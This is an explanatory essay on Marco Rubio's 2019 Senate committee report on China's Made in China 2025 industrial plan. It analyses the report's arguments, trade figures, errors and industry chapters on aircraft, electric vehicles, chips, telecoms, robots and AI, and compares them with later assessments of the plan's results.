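# Marco Rubio's 2019 Senate Report on China's "Made in China 2025" Plan

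## What the report is and what it argues

*Made in China 2025 and the Future of American Industry* is a report on Chinese industrial policy, meaning government action to build up particular industries or kinds of production. The US Senate Committee on Small Business and Entrepreneurship, then chaired by Marco Rubio, a Republican senator from Florida, published it on 12 February 2019. The report examines Made in China 2025 (MIC2025), a ten-year plan the Chinese government announced in 2015 to upgrade manufacturing in ten advanced industries. Rubio's staff go through the ten industries one at a time, compare Chinese with American exports, and recommend changes to US trade, tax and small-business policy. Their central conclusion is that the United States cannot avoid having its own industrial policy. The report includes only a few sentences on artificial intelligence.

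The report is closer to a chairman's staff paper than to a formal committee report, though the name of the Senate Committee on Small Business and Entrepreneurship is on the cover. In its press release, the committee called it the first product of the Project for Strong Labor Markets and National Development, a policy group that Rubio had formed from his committee staff. Only Rubio signed the report, and it contains no record of a committee vote and no statement from the Democratic minority.

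The people involved have described differently whose report it is. The committee held a hearing under the same title on 27 February. Rubio says in the printed record, the Senate Committee on Small Business and Entrepreneurship's *Made in China 2025 and the Future of American Industry* (2019), that "the Committee produced a report". Benjamin Cardin of Maryland, the committee's senior Democrat, called it Rubio's "recent report" and applauded the staff for it, though that does not mean he signed it. Five years later Rubio's personal office published a sequel, the Office of Senator Marco Rubio's *The World China Made* (2024). Its introduction, also published separately as the Office of Senator Marco Rubio's *Report on Chinese Manufacturing Strategy* (2024), credits the 2019 report to the office alone.

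### The Chinese plan

MIC2025 began as a notice that the State Council, China's cabinet, issued on 8 May 2015. The State Council (2015) described Chinese manufacturing as large but not strong: weak in innovation, wasteful of energy, short of famous brands, and dependent on foreigners for core technology and high-end equipment. Its remedy was to move up the value chain by taking over the stages of production that need more skill and earn more profit.

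The ten fields are information technology, machine tools and robots, aerospace, advanced ships and ocean equipment, railway equipment, energy-saving and new-energy vehicles (including electric and fuel-cell cars), power equipment, farm machinery, new materials, and medicines and medical devices. The Senate staff took their list from the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR), the agency that runs American trade policy. The first field on that list is "artificial intelligence and next-generation information technology", but the Chinese heading doesn't include artificial intelligence.

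The plan covers the first of three stages. China should become a manufacturing power by 2025, reach the middle rank of those powers by 2035, and be at the front by 2049, the centenary of the People's Republic. The Senate report gives the last date as 2049 in one place and, quoting USTR, as 2045 in another. The slip probably comes from the Chinese text, where the State Council wrote of "three decades of hard work" leading up to the centenary, because three decades from 2015 is 2045.

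The numerical targets for these stages come from two documents. The State Council's plan called for domestic producers to supply 40 percent of China's demand for core components and key basic materials by 2020, and 70 percent by 2025. (Cardin overstated this self-sufficiency target considerably when he told the hearing that China wanted to be 70 percent self-sufficient in high-tech industries as a whole.) The market shares for each industry are in a separate technology roadmap, which the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2015), a body under the State Council, put on its website that October. American companies learned of the roadmap early. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *China's Next Generation Industrial Policy*, the Chamber translated it in late 2015 and passed it to firms and governments.

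The roadmap targets are high. The Congressional Research Service's *Made in China 2025 and China's Industrial Policies* (2026) lists domestic market shares of 70 percent for industrial robots, 80 percent for electric vehicles and advanced ships, and more than 90 percent for farm machinery. Other summaries give slightly different figures, perhaps because some targets are for 2025 and others for 2030. A few targets are for the world market, such as the 40 percent share for general-purpose aeroplanes listed in BloombergQuint's *As Trump Weighs Tariffs, China's Industrial Ambitions Loom Large* (2018).

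China's government calls these targets non-binding and unofficial. Brad Setser, an economist at the Council on Foreign Relations, testified at the February hearing about why they might matter anyway. In excerpts in the Senate Committee on Small Business and Entrepreneurship's *Rubio Chairs Hearing on His Made in China 2025 Report*, he used aircraft as an example. The state owns the three major Chinese airlines, so Beijing can send them instructions instead of setting a formal quota on imported planes. A foreign maker can then lose the market without any clear breach of World Trade Organization (WTO) rules to complain about.

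The State Council wanted a process led by the market and guided by the government, but it called for extensive government support through loans from state policy banks, tax relief, government purchasing, and help for Chinese firms buying companies abroad. The Congressional Research Service also lists state investment funds, which often take a stake or a board seat in the firms they finance, and joint ventures, in which a foreign company must take a Chinese partner to operate in the country. Joint ventures can transfer technology because the partner learns how the foreign firm makes its product. Rubio's report focuses most on what happens after the transfer. It draws on USTR's account of an older Chinese science plan, in which firms first obtain foreign technology and, in the fourth and last stage, "re-innovate", improving on it until they have their own internationally competitive products.

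The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, judged in *Made in China 2025* (2025) that, a decade after the plan's launch, China had met or exceeded many of its targets and fallen short on others.

### Tariffs, talks and the China shock

The report came out during the US-China trade war. In 2018 the US Trade Representative had found Chinese technology-transfer practices unfair under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, and the Trump administration had used that law to impose tariffs on Chinese goods, including goods from MIC2025 industries. By February 2019 the two governments were negotiating, and the United States had postponed a further tariff increase until 1 March. The journalist Wendy Wu reported at the time that two American business groups had counted more than 100 MIC2025-related policies in 24 Chinese provinces and cities, and that the plan would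 probably be a focus of the talks.

Rubio's staff looked beyond the talks to earlier harm from Chinese competition. After China joined the WTO in 2001, its cheaper goods replaced American ones in the US market and many factory workers lost their jobs. Economists call this the China shock, a term the staff took from David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson. The first wave hit electronics, furniture, plastics, metals and vehicle parts. The staff feared that MIC2025, if it worked, would do the same to capital goods such as machinery, aircraft and trains, which America was supposed to sell more of once trade with China opened up.

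A small-business committee came to write about Chinese planning because large manufacturers buy from small ones. The staff cite a 2017 study by Mercedes Delgado and Karen Mills in which supply-chain industries account for 44 million jobs, 37 percent of the US total. If a large producer loses its market, its suppliers lose a customer and have less money to survive on while they look for another.

### The argument

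Stripped of its history, the argument has four steps:

1. States want industries with high productivity and plenty of well-paid work, and they compete for them.
2. International rules restrain this competition without ending it. Someone still has to decide which countries may join, how to settle disputes and which breaches to punish, and each decision puts some interests above others.
3. A government that declines to favour any industry has therefore also set a priority. "'Not choosing' is a choice, however it is made."
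4. So the question worth asking is how a state should organise its economy, since it will organise it somehow.

China's membership of the WTO is the main evidence for the second step of the argument. The staff list some practices drawn from real cases: junk patents that Chinese firms use to retaliate against foreign lawsuits, certification rules that slow down imported machinery, and state credit that is neutral on paper but goes to exporters in practice. The staff think trade law has no good categories for deciding whether such practices are unfair. They quote Robert Lighthizer, the US Trade Representative in 2019, who told a congressional commission in 2010 that WTO commitments "are not religious obligations".

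The staff then look for a course between free trade for its own sake and a protectionist retreat. They cite Alexander Hamilton, the first Treasury secretary, who wrote in 1791 that the case against promoting manufactures would have great force if all nations practised free trade, but that they did not. They use Ronald Reagan's 1987 tariffs on Japanese semiconductor products as a Republican precedent. They take their policy design from the economist Dani Rodrik, who argues that governments should support activities rather than sectors, give incentives only to new activities, and favour dynamic ones whether or not they are in manufacturing. With rules like these, the staff say, "dynamism" can itself be the aim of industrial policy, and start-ups would gain more from it than large established firms.

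The staff do not clearly keep to Rodrik's rules. Their chapters follow ten sectors that Beijing selected, and several of their defensive proposals apply to exactly those sectors. They also want more manufacturing in particular. One paragraph presents as "general lessons" that factory work is better and more stable than work in financial services, that physical capital does more for towns than digital capital, and that skills do not move easily between industries. Some of these claims may well be right, but the paragraph gives no sources for them, and much of the case for manufacturing depends on them. Without them, a preference for dynamic activities could just as well mean a preference for software.

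The report also draws on Joe Studwell's *How Asia Works*, which explains East Asian growth through "export discipline". Governments gave firms subsidies and protection on condition that they exported, and cut off those that failed. Firms could not win foreign sales by lobbying at home. The report uses the idea mainly to justify measuring China's progress by its exports. Studwell also argues that export discipline stops industrial policy from becoming a gift to well-connected companies, but none of the report's recommendations would make American support depend on export results.

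### Does "not choosing is a choice" settle the matter?

The four-step argument supports a weaker conclusion than the staff draws, because "industrial policy" can mean two things. In the broad sense, it covers any public decision that affects which industries grow, including tax law, patent law and trade agreements. In the narrow sense, it means deliberately building up chosen industries, which a government can decline to do. The argument shows that industrial policy in the broad sense is unavoidable, but most of the controversy is about the narrow sense.

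An advocate of neutral rules could accept every step of this argument and still prefer neutrality, because officials know less than firms about which products will succeed, and firms will lobby for whatever favours are on offer. The staff partly concede this, writing that states "may choose the wrong priorities" and may pursue them badly. The argument does rule out defending the existing arrangement on the ground that it involves no policy. This is useful because people often treat the market outcome as nobody's decision. But even if states cannot abstain, the case for active choice needs evidence that governments which select industries tend to do better than governments which set general rules. The staff cite Japan, South Korea, the early United States and the American government's role in developing digital technology. These are mostly successes, so they do not show how often such policies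 fail.

Rubio seemed to recognize the difficulty with the term "industrial policy". At the hearing he asked for "some level of government engagement", but said he did not mean the kind of industrial policy "where we are doing the same things they are doing".

The staff acknowledge weaknesses in the Chinese model. Debt-funded investment needs credible returns, and state-firm managers worried about Communist Party politics are poorly placed to find them. Households bear part of the cost through suppressed savings, so the workers who create the growth may not benefit from it. Central planning wastes resources and creates interests that block later reform, and formal targets can be impossible to meet or distract officials from deeper problems. In the opening letter, Rubio calls the whole model "fundamentally flawed".

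Rubio said at the hearing that the plan does not have to succeed completely to be a threat. This seems right, since a subsidised Chinese factory that never earns back its cost can still bankrupt an unsubsidised competitor in Ohio. But this is a much better argument for defence, such as duties on subsidised imports, than for imitation. If planning wastes money in China, supporters of an American version have to explain why it would waste less. The staff offer Rodrik's rules as the explanation, but they follow those rules loosely.

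### What the staff left out

The report focuses on commercial effects and discusses national security and the difference between the two political systems only where they affect business. The staff write that a broader approach is outside the committee's jurisdiction and that other congressional bodies already take it. They admit that this is limiting for a country where economics, security and politics are hard to separate. The report does not keep strictly to this scope, since it recommends export controls (licence requirements for selling certain technology abroad) on security-sensitive products. Rubio also told the hearing that the challenge from China was "ultimately one of national security".

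For many people, the best reason to have an industrial policy is that a country may want a factory at home in case of war or embargo, even when buying abroad is cheaper. The report sets this reason aside, so the staff had to make their case on jobs, wages and productivity alone.

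## What its trade figures and industry studies show

Rubio's staff at the Senate Small Business Committee give two reasons, besides Studwell's export discipline, for judging MIC2025 by exports. A government can push its own citizens and companies to buy domestic goods, but it has no such power over foreigners, so exports have to face real competition. The staff also do not fully trust Chinese statistics, and exports are easier to verify because the importing countries record them too.

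These are good reasons, but subsidies can also increase foreign sales. The staff describe state-backed loans that let China's train maker undercut its rivals abroad, and they cite Myrto Kalouptsidi's finding that subsidies cut Chinese shipyards' costs by 13 to 20 percent between 2006 and 2012. Exporters also sometimes face little competition. In a 2024 follow-up report, Rubio's office notes that Russia is China's main export market for tractors, and that this market has quadrupled since the war in Ukraine began. The growth probably has more to do with Russia's isolation than with the quality of the tractors.

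### The basket of 32 goods

The report's main chart covers exports of 32 kinds of costly machinery and vehicles from 2001 to 2017. For each product, the staff take a country's share of world exports by value. They then average these shares, giving more weight to products with larger world exports in 2017.

Suppose the basket held two goods, with world exports worth 80 and 20, and China had 5 percent of the first market and 30 percent of the second. A simple average of its shares would be 17.5 percent. The weighted average would be 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 30 = 10 percent, which is China's share of total exports of the two goods (4 + 6 out of 100). The staff use the 2017 weights for every year, so a country's line moves only when its share of some product changes.

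By 2017, China's share of these exports had nearly caught up with that of the United States. The extended chart in the 2024 follow-up shows that China's share then passed the U.S. share and kept rising. However, the scale of the 2019 chart stops at 12 percent, so the two countries together supplied less than a quarter of these exports. Other countries supplied the rest, and China may have taken some of its gains from them.

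The choice of goods also affects the chart. The staff leave out aircraft, as the chart's title discloses, but give no reason. Finished aircraft are the strongest American export, and in 2017 the industry had the largest trade surplus in US manufacturing. Including them would raise the American line and lower the Chinese one. Some of the goods that remain are fairly inexpensive. The customs category for air pumps also covers table fans, and the one for transformers and converters covers phone chargers. Passenger cars, which are mostly consumer goods, count heavily because the world trades so many of them.

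### Gross exports and value added

Customs statistics record gross exports, the full price of a product as it leaves the country. Suppose China exports a machine for $100 that contains $60 of German and Japanese parts, and the United States exports one for $80 that contains $20 of foreign parts. China has higher gross exports, but the United States has more value added, $60 to China's $40, because value added excludes the cost of imported parts. Value added is a better measure of whether China is moving up the value chain, since a country can raise its gross exports just by assembling more foreign parts.

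The staff write that they also use value-added data from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, because customs data does not separate out foreign components. But none of the report's 14 figures cites the OECD data. This omission matters most for electronics, where Chinese factories use many imported chips.

Gross exports can overstate or understate China's industrial strength. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission found that China's share of world farm-machinery exports rose from 9.3 percent in 2015 to 11.6 percent in 2023, apparently with help from foreign-owned factories in China. But foreign brands held about 80 percent of the Chinese market for high-end machines. China's rail exports fell from $5.4 billion to $3.8 billion over the same years, even though its high-speed network more than doubled and its train maker remained a world leader.

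Two other charts in the 2019 report, which support its tax proposals, divide a country's investment in things like buildings and equipment by the stock-market value of its companies. The staff use them to argue that America invests too little. But the ratio falls when share prices rise, even if investment stays the same. If investment is $3 trillion and the market is worth $15 trillion, the ratio is 20 percent. If share prices then double, it drops to 10 percent. The ratio is also hard to compare across countries. Many German manufacturers, for example, are family firms with no listed shares, so their factories count as investment but the firms add nothing to the market's value. Investment as a share of national income would have avoided both problems.

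Two weeks after the report came out, Brad Setser, whose work the staff cite several times, answered in testimony that China in general still lagged. His assessment was more cautious than the one in the main chart.

### Aircraft

Civil aircraft were the top American export to China in 2017, worth $16.3 billion, and Rubio's staff treat these sales as the best result of trade with China. China wants to make its own aircraft, and in 2008 it set up a state company, the Commercial Aircraft Corporation of China (COMAC), to build the C919, a passenger jet similar to the Boeing 737. In early 2019 the C919 was still in testing, but it reportedly had more than 1,000 orders and commitments, nearly all from Chinese airlines.

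Setser estimated that sales of 1,000 C919s would reduce Boeing's 737 sales by about 500, presumably because Airbus would lose the other 500. The staff add that this is about a quarter of all the aircraft Boeing had sold to China until then. The C919 could take these sales without being as good as a 737 because its customers would be state-owned airlines.

The estimate depended on COMAC filling the orders, as the staff say, but it has filled few so far. According to the Commission, COMAC delivered its first C919 in 2023 and only 13 in 2024. By Setser's ratio, the 2024 deliveries equal six or seven lost Boeing sales. At that pace COMAC would need 77 years to deliver 1,000 planes, though it is expanding its factories. Only Chinese-owned airlines have confirmed orders, and European regulators do not expect to certify the plane before 2028. A Chinese engine that was supposed to be in commercial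 use by 2025 was still in trials.

The staff also seem to have misreported the targets. Citing a newspaper, they write that China wanted 20 percent of the world market for commercial aircraft by 2025, and 40 percent for regional planes. The Commission, which used the Chinese roadmap, gives the target for large jets as 10 percent of China's *domestic* market, a much smaller threat to Boeing. China missed that target, reaching 7 percent. The Commission lists 10 to 20 percent of the world market for turboprops (propeller planes with turbine engines), and 40 percent only for general-purpose aeroplanes.

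Setser's reasoning better fits what happened with a smaller COMAC jet, the C909. It has a shorter range and burns more fuel than comparable foreign planes, yet Chinese airlines have bought no foreign regional jets since COMAC began delivering it in 2015. The Brazilian maker Embraer closed its Chinese plant. If COMAC learns to build the C919 in large numbers, Boeing could lose sales in China the same way.

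However, America would not lose the whole value of each 737, because the C919 is partly American. Rubio's office points out that its landing gear, flight controls and electrical system come from the United States. A joint venture between GE and the French company Safran makes its engines. The 2019 report also cites a study by the research institute RAND, which found at least ten American suppliers with joint ventures in the programme. Instead of openly opposing the requirement to form these ventures, they asked the US government to help them win contracts. Rubio's staff conclude that a trade policy built around what companies want can work against the country's interest. This is one of the better arguments in the report, and it doesn't depend on how many C919s COMAC sells.

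### Electric vehicles

The staff were less sure about electric vehicles, which they used to illustrate the risks of planning. They cited an estimate by Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that China spent $58.8 billion supporting the industry between 2009 and 2017, about 42 percent of the value of all the vehicles sold. The government subsidised manufacturers, exempted buyers from sales tax, and limited licence plates for petrol cars but not for electric ones. It wanted domestic firms to sell 2 million electric and other new-energy vehicles a year by 2020 and 3 million by 2025.

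The staff doubted that people would want electric cars without government help. China had more than 100 makers, the industry was not yet profitable, and profits at BYD, the largest, had fallen 72 percent in the first half of 2018 after subsidy cuts. But the staff also warned that American manufacturers might be unable to keep up if world demand moved to electric cars.

China was right to bet on demand for electric vehicles. By the Commission's figures, it sold 3.5 million domestic vehicles in 2021, meeting its target four years early. In 2024 buyers in China took 11 million of the 17 million electric vehicles sold worldwide, and Chinese brands had 62 percent of the world market. BYD's sales rose from 69,222 vehicles in 2015 to almost 4.3 million in 2024, and in April 2025 it outsold Tesla in Europe for the first time. The staff's worry about profits was better founded than their worry about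 demand, because China built so many factories that most of its electric-car and battery companies still lose money.

Most of this success came from sales within China, which the staff considered weaker evidence. They list a target of selling at least 10 percent of China's new-energy vehicles abroad. The Commission's figures imply that Chinese brands sold only about 5 percent of their electric vehicles outside China in 2024, when they held 91 percent of the Chinese market. Judging the plan strictly by exports would have understated its clearest success. It would also have missed much of the harm to foreign carmakers, who lost customers in China as well as in other countries.

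### Errors in the report

Some of the report's numbers are wrong. The electric-vehicle chapter says that Tesla received a $451.8 billion loan from the US Department of Energy in 2010, which would be more than seven times China's support for its entire electric-vehicle industry. The loan was $465 million, and Tesla's final repayment in 2013 was $451.8 million. The error does not affect the argument, which is only that Tesla also had government help.

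The railway chapter contains a more serious mistake. The staff compare the 2017 revenue of Union Pacific, an American freight railway, which they give as $21.2 billion, with that of the state-owned China Railway Corporation, which they give as $283 million. The Chinese figure is apparently profit. The company's revenue was about a trillion yuan, or roughly $150 billion, so Union Pacific was far smaller. The comparison therefore does not support the staff's claim that American railways are doing well.

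The report also contains smaller errors. The main chart's title refers to 32 goods, but its footnote refers to 33. The aircraft chapter says that Boeing "has begun the development" of the 737 Max, although airlines had been flying it since 2017.

### Did the plan work?

Rubio's office and the Commission's staff have both assessed the plan's results. The office looked at whether China had become competitive in each of the ten industries, and found that it led the world in four, had made substantial progress in five, and had fallen short in one. The Commission's staff compared results with the targets in the Chinese roadmap and concluded that China had broadly met its goals in about half of the industries. The commissioners do not necessarily endorse the staff's paper. The last column of the table counts the individual targets the staff scored.

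| Industry | Office of Senator Marco Rubio | U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Electric vehicles | Leader | Met 3 of 3 |
| Power equipment | Leader | Met 1 of 2, partly met 1 |
| Ships | Leader | Met 1 of 3, partly met 2 |
| Railway equipment | Leader | Met 1 of 2 |
| Aerospace | Progress | Met 4 of 5 in space, 0 of 7 in aviation |
| Medicines and medical devices | Progress | Met 2 of 2 in medicines, 1 of 3 in devices |
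| New materials | Progress | Unclear |
| Robots and machine tools | Progress | Met 1 of 5, partly met 1 |
| Chips | Progress | Met 0 of 3 |
| Farm machinery | Fell short | Met 0 of 3, partly met 1 |

China met 14 of these 40 targets, partly met 5 and missed 19, with 2 unclear. This tally looks worse than "about half" because the Commission's staff counted ships and medical products as successes despite mixed results. The result also depends heavily on which targets are counted. The Commission notes that the *South China Morning Post*, a Hong Kong newspaper, reviewed more than 260 targets in 2024 and found that China had achieved 86 percent of them.

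The two evaluations differ more in what they count than in the facts. The Office of Senator Marco Rubio credits China for the size of its rail industry, while the Commission notes that China's train maker made only 16 percent of its sales abroad, against a target of 40 percent. China missed every chip target the Commission scored, but some of those targets were unrealistic from the start, and China could miss them and still become a much stronger competitor.

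Meeting a target does not show that the plan caused the result. Rubio's office says it did not try to determine whether China's policies helped or harmed. The Commission thinks state support worked best where firms could enter easily and learn by producing in large numbers, and worst where a few foreign companies held the key technology. But it also says that the planners based their targets partly on forecasts, and that China was already on course to dominate shipbuilding and electrical equipment before 2015. Meeting a target in industries like these mostly shows that the forecast was accurate. Chinese firms, for example, already had more than 95 percent of the domestic wind-turbine market by the year the plan came out.

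Electric vehicles are the best case for a causal effect. From 2015 to 2019, a car needed a Chinese battery to qualify for subsidies, which gave Chinese battery makers a protected market just as demand was growing. But support for the industry began years before MIC2025, so it is hard to say what the plan itself added. The case is weaker for commercial drones. The Chinese company DJI has almost 70 percent of the world market and had state funding, but the roadmap set only vague goals for drones.

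Neither evaluation compares the gains with their cost. The Commission estimates that China spent 1.7 percent of its national income on industrial policy in 2019, more than it spent on defence. Whether the spending was worthwhile depends on what the same money would have done elsewhere in the economy.

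## What it says about chips, telecoms equipment, robots and AI

Rubio's 2019 report covers chips, telecoms equipment and AI in one short chapter, because MIC2025 groups most of this work under next-generation information technology. Robots have their own chapter. The evidence in both chapters is more uneven than the trade data, and is strongest on chips and weakest on AI.

### Chips

Chips, also called semiconductors or integrated circuits, store and process information in nearly all electronic equipment. The Chinese Academy of Engineering put chips and the equipment for making them first in its roadmap for MIC2025. The goals Rubio's staff list for the industry are growth of 20 percent a year and a supply chain that matches "advanced international levels" by 2030. Growing 20 percent a year would make the industry about six times as large after ten years.

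China was starting from a weak position in chips. The staff cite a CNN figure that more than 90 percent of its chips came from foreign sources in 2017. They trace this dependence mainly to production, not to design or testing. Chip factories build tiny circuits in layers on discs of silicon, using machines from a few specialised firms such as ASML in the Netherlands. The staff cite a *Financial Times* report that China could produce only what ASML could make fifteen years earlier. One analyst they quote compared China's position to fighting a war without guns. President Xi Jinping had recently pledged $150 billion to support the industry.

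The staff were right about chipmaking equipment. China was 16 percent self-sufficient in it in late 2024, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, while the roadmap had called for 50 percent by 2020. In 2023, Chinese suppliers met 9.6 percent of domestic demand for equipment that makes more advanced chips. The Congressional Research Service still listed chipmaking tools among China's foreign dependencies in June 2026.

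China also still buys most of its chips from abroad. The Commission's staff put China's self-sufficiency at 16.6 percent in 2020 and expected it to reach about 30 percent by the end of 2025. If these figures are comparable with the one for 2017, foreign suppliers' share fell from more than 90 percent to about 70 percent in eight years. That is real progress, but 30 percent is still far below the 50 percent that the roadmap projected for 2020. Dan Kim and John VerWey, two semiconductor analysts cited by the Commission, thought such projections required "highly questionable assumptions" about how competitive Chinese chipmakers already were.

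But China could build a large chip industry by buying tools instead of making them. The Congressional Research Service reports that US exports of chipmaking equipment to China have grown nearly fourfold since 2014. China has expanded fastest in older kinds of chips, which go into cars, household electronics and many weapons. Its share of world production capacity for older logic chips, which process data, rose from 19 percent in 2015 to 33 percent in 2023. Its total capacity for older chips grew more than four times as fast as world demand. Powerchip, a Taiwanese chipmaker, has said it is moving into other products because of Chinese competition. The analyst's comparison with guns therefore applies mainly when foreign governments block tool sales.

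From October 2022, the United States and its partners restricted exports of the best equipment for making advanced chips. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC still produced a fairly advanced processor for a Huawei phone in 2023 by pushing older machines to their limits. The Commission doubts that this method can meet China's needs, because it is inefficient and too few of the chips work. Many analysts place China at least two years behind the leading chipmakers. The gap partly reflects the weakness that Rubio's staff saw in 2019, and later American efforts to prolong that weakness probably added to it.

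The 2019 report missed one bottleneck in chip design. Chinese companies may have been good at designing chips at the time, but they needed foreign software to do it. In 2024, Rubio's office found that China relied on a handful of Western firms for this software and for the machines that print circuit patterns.

The government money did arrive, with state-led investment in chips since 2014 passing $150 billion by 2024. That was roughly three times what the United States set aside for chip production in its CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. Some of the Chinese money went to Tsinghua Unigroup, a state-backed company that expanded too far. Its decline led to corruption prosecutions. Yet YMTC, a memory-chip maker that Tsinghua Unigroup used to own, reportedly makes the most advanced product of its type on the market. China is also strong in the last stage of production, when factories assemble, test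 and package chips. Rubio's office overstates this strength a little by counting Amkor, which has its headquarters in Arizona, as a Chinese company.

### Telecoms equipment and the party-state

The telecoms targets were shares of the world market. By 2025 Chinese producers were supposed to have 40 percent of sales of mobile network equipment, 45 percent of handsets and 20 percent of handset chips. Similar targets covered internet routers and switches (25 percent) and advanced computers and servers (40 percent).

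China was much closer to its goals for telecoms equipment than to its goals for chips. Huawei was already the largest maker of telecoms equipment. In 2018 it overtook Apple to become the second-largest maker of smartphones, after Samsung, and it aimed to be the largest by 2020. When China joined the WTO, it exported fewer information and communication goods than the United States. By 2017 its exports of these goods were larger by $151 billion for intermediate goods, which are parts for other products, and by $111 billion for capital goods, which businesses use as equipment.

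These figures are gross exports, so they include the foreign chips inside Chinese equipment. The staff do not mention this, although they report China's dependence on foreign chips one page earlier.

The Congressional Research Service now ranks China as a world leader in communications equipment and says the country has mostly localised production. It is less clear whether Chinese firms reached 40 percent of the network market or 45 percent of the handset market, because the Commission's scorecard for information technology covers only chips. Huawei briefly became the largest smartphone maker in 2020, then lost much of that business when US rules cut it off from the foreign factories that made its chips.

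The staff also claim that the Chinese government uses its technology companies, including private ones, "as an arm of the state's national apparatus". As evidence, they cite the Communist Party committees that many of these companies already had, and a 2018 proposal by China's securities regulator to make every listed company set up a Party group. They add that officials had considered buying stakes in private technology firms and taking seats on their boards. They also cite Wang Xiaochuan, the head of a Chinese search-engine company, who said that firms that went along with the state could expect massive support, while those that wanted to go their own way would find things painful.

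This evidence shows that the state could put heavy pressure on private firms, but it doesn't show that the state was running them. Two of the measures were still proposals. A Party committee gives officials a way to influence a company, but someone would have to look at the company's decisions to know how often they use it. Wang's warning also implies that companies still had interests of their own, since otherwise there would be no need to reward or punish them. State funds have since continued to take stakes and board seats, so the claim has probably become more accurate.

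According to the report, the five largest American technology companies spent $228 billion on dividends and share buybacks between 2015 and 2017, while the top five Chinese ones spent $10.7 billion and invested the rest of their spare cash. This fits the report's general complaint that American firms invest too little, but it is weak evidence of state direction because young, fast-growing companies in any country usually pay out less to shareholders.

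### Robots

According to the report, robots show most clearly how Chinese and American attitudes to economic development differ. In 2017 Chinese factories installed 138,000 industrial robots, compared with 46,000 in Japan and 34,000 in the United States. Made in China 2025 called for a tenfold increase to 1.8 million units, and for Chinese manufacturers to raise their share of the home market from 30 to 70 percent.

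A large country will install many robots because it has many factories, so the staff also use rankings of robots per worker from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank. The United States ranked seventh, and China was behind most developed countries. ITIF then adjusted for wages, because a robot saves more money where workers are expensive. This moved China up to third and the United States down to sixteenth.

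Rubio's office notes that China passed the United States in robots per manufacturing worker in 2021. China installed 290,258 robots in 2022, more than the rest of the world combined, and by 2025 it had 41 percent of all industrial robots in use.

China's robot makers have done less well. By the Commission's figures, their share of the Chinese market rose from 18 percent in 2015 to 52 percent in 2024, still well below the target of 70 percent. They compete mainly on price, in simpler machines, and they import 90 percent of their advanced ball screws, the parts that turn a motor's rotation into precise straight movement. The Chinese appliance maker Midea owns Kuka, one of the world's leading robot companies, but bought it from its German owners. The best-known firms founded in China each have less than 2 percent of the world market by value. In computer-controlled machine tools, which cut and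 shape metal, Chinese firms had about a third of their home market, against a target of 80 percent by 2025.

#### Do slow productivity figures clear robots of blame?

In the robot chapter, the staff also object to blaming the loss of American factory jobs more on automation than on trade, as many American politicians and economists did. They quote the Harvard economist Lawrence Katz, who said that over the long run automation had mattered far more than moving work abroad. The staff argue that this view excuses the policy decisions behind the losses and makes Americans suspicious of machines that could raise their wages.

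The staff's main argument against the claim that robots are taking jobs is that growth in productivity, the amount produced per worker, had slowed. They reason that if robots were replacing workers, companies would be making more with fewer people, and productivity growth would speed up. They add that other countries have more robots than the United States and have gained manufacturing jobs.

The productivity argument leaves out output growth. Job growth is roughly output growth minus productivity growth, so employment can fall even when productivity grows slowly, if output grows more slowly still. For example, if productivity grows by 1 percent in a year and output by half a percent, employment falls by about half a percent.

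National productivity figures can also hide changes in factories. For example, an economy might have 1,000 workers who each produce 100 units a year, with 100 of them in manufacturing. If robots then allow 80 people to do all the factory work, factory productivity rises by 25 percent. The 20 workers who lose their jobs move to service jobs, where they produce only 50 units each. Total output rises from 100,000 to 101,000 units, so national productivity grows by just 1 percent. Spread over ten years, that would add about a tenth of a percentage point to annual growth, which a slowdown elsewhere in the economy could easily hide.

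The staff quote a better version of the argument from Oren Cass, then at the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank. Between 1947 and 1972 American productivity almost doubled, so the same output required about half as many workers. But output also grew, and the share of the population working was the same at the end as at the start. Cass is right that the effect on jobs depends on output, which is a good reason to doubt predictions of mass unemployment. However, the staff ignore output in their own inference.

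The staff's international comparison doesn't show that robots create factory jobs, because a car industry that is winning customers will probably both buy robots and hire people. China also has a special reason to automate, as the staff acknowledge, because its working-age population is shrinking. The effect of robots that fill vacancies in Guangdong is therefore little guide to their effect in a Michigan town where people are looking for work.

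The slowdown is still evidence against the idea that robots were suddenly replacing workers throughout the American economy. It does not refute Katz, who was talking about a much longer period. Automation may have eliminated most factory jobs over several generations while Chinese imports caused more of the losses after 2001.

### Artificial intelligence

The report says very little about AI. It mentions AI in the name of one of the ten industries, in a summary point next to 5G, and in a short passage about technologies that are "not yet commercially viable". Almost all its evidence on AI is in one sentence, taken from a *South China Morning Post* feature by Pablo Robles, which states that China's AI industry had grown 67 percent in the past year and had produced more patents and research papers than the American industry. The report does not discuss AI safety.

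None of these figures measures how good Chinese AI was. A growth rate means little without the size of the industry, since a small industry can grow 67 percent and remain small. That rate is also hard to reconcile with the claim that AI was not yet commercially viable. A patent count gives a minor variation on an existing method the same weight as a major invention, and companies may file more patents when the government rewards them for it. The staff should have been wary of patent counts, because they complain elsewhere in the report about Chinese "junk patents". Paper counts are somewhat better because they show how many people are working in a field, but they don't show whose systems work best.

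In 2024 Rubio's office used stricter measures and admitted that Chinese patents and research were often of low quality. It counted international patent applications, which are harder to obtain than domestic ones, and found 70,015 from China in 2022 and 59,056 from the United States. It also cited an Australian Strategic Policy Institute study of the most influential papers, which found China ahead in 37 of 44 critical technologies. The American leads were mostly in computing, vaccines and space. These measures cover technology in general and are still based on research instead of product tests.

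The 2019 report's claim about quantum research is even weaker. The staff write that China had invested more than 30 times as much as the United States in the field, but they cite a *Fortune* article from July 2015. They also compare a planned $10 billion Chinese laboratory with American spending of about $200 million a year, although the laboratory's cost would be spread over several years. In the Australian study, the United States was still ahead in quantum computing research.

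#### Was AI part of Made in China 2025?

The Senate report's industry label that includes AI matches China's plan only loosely. The plan's first industry consists of chips, communications equipment and software. In the plan's opening part, the State Council wrote about cloud computing, big data and "smart manufacturing", in which factories use connected digital equipment. Senate staff took the label from the US Trade Representative's 2018 findings, but it was already in use in Washington by then. The think tank ITIF, which produced the robot rankings, had listed AI among the plan's industries in a filing to the Trade Representative five months before those findings came out (ITIF 2017).

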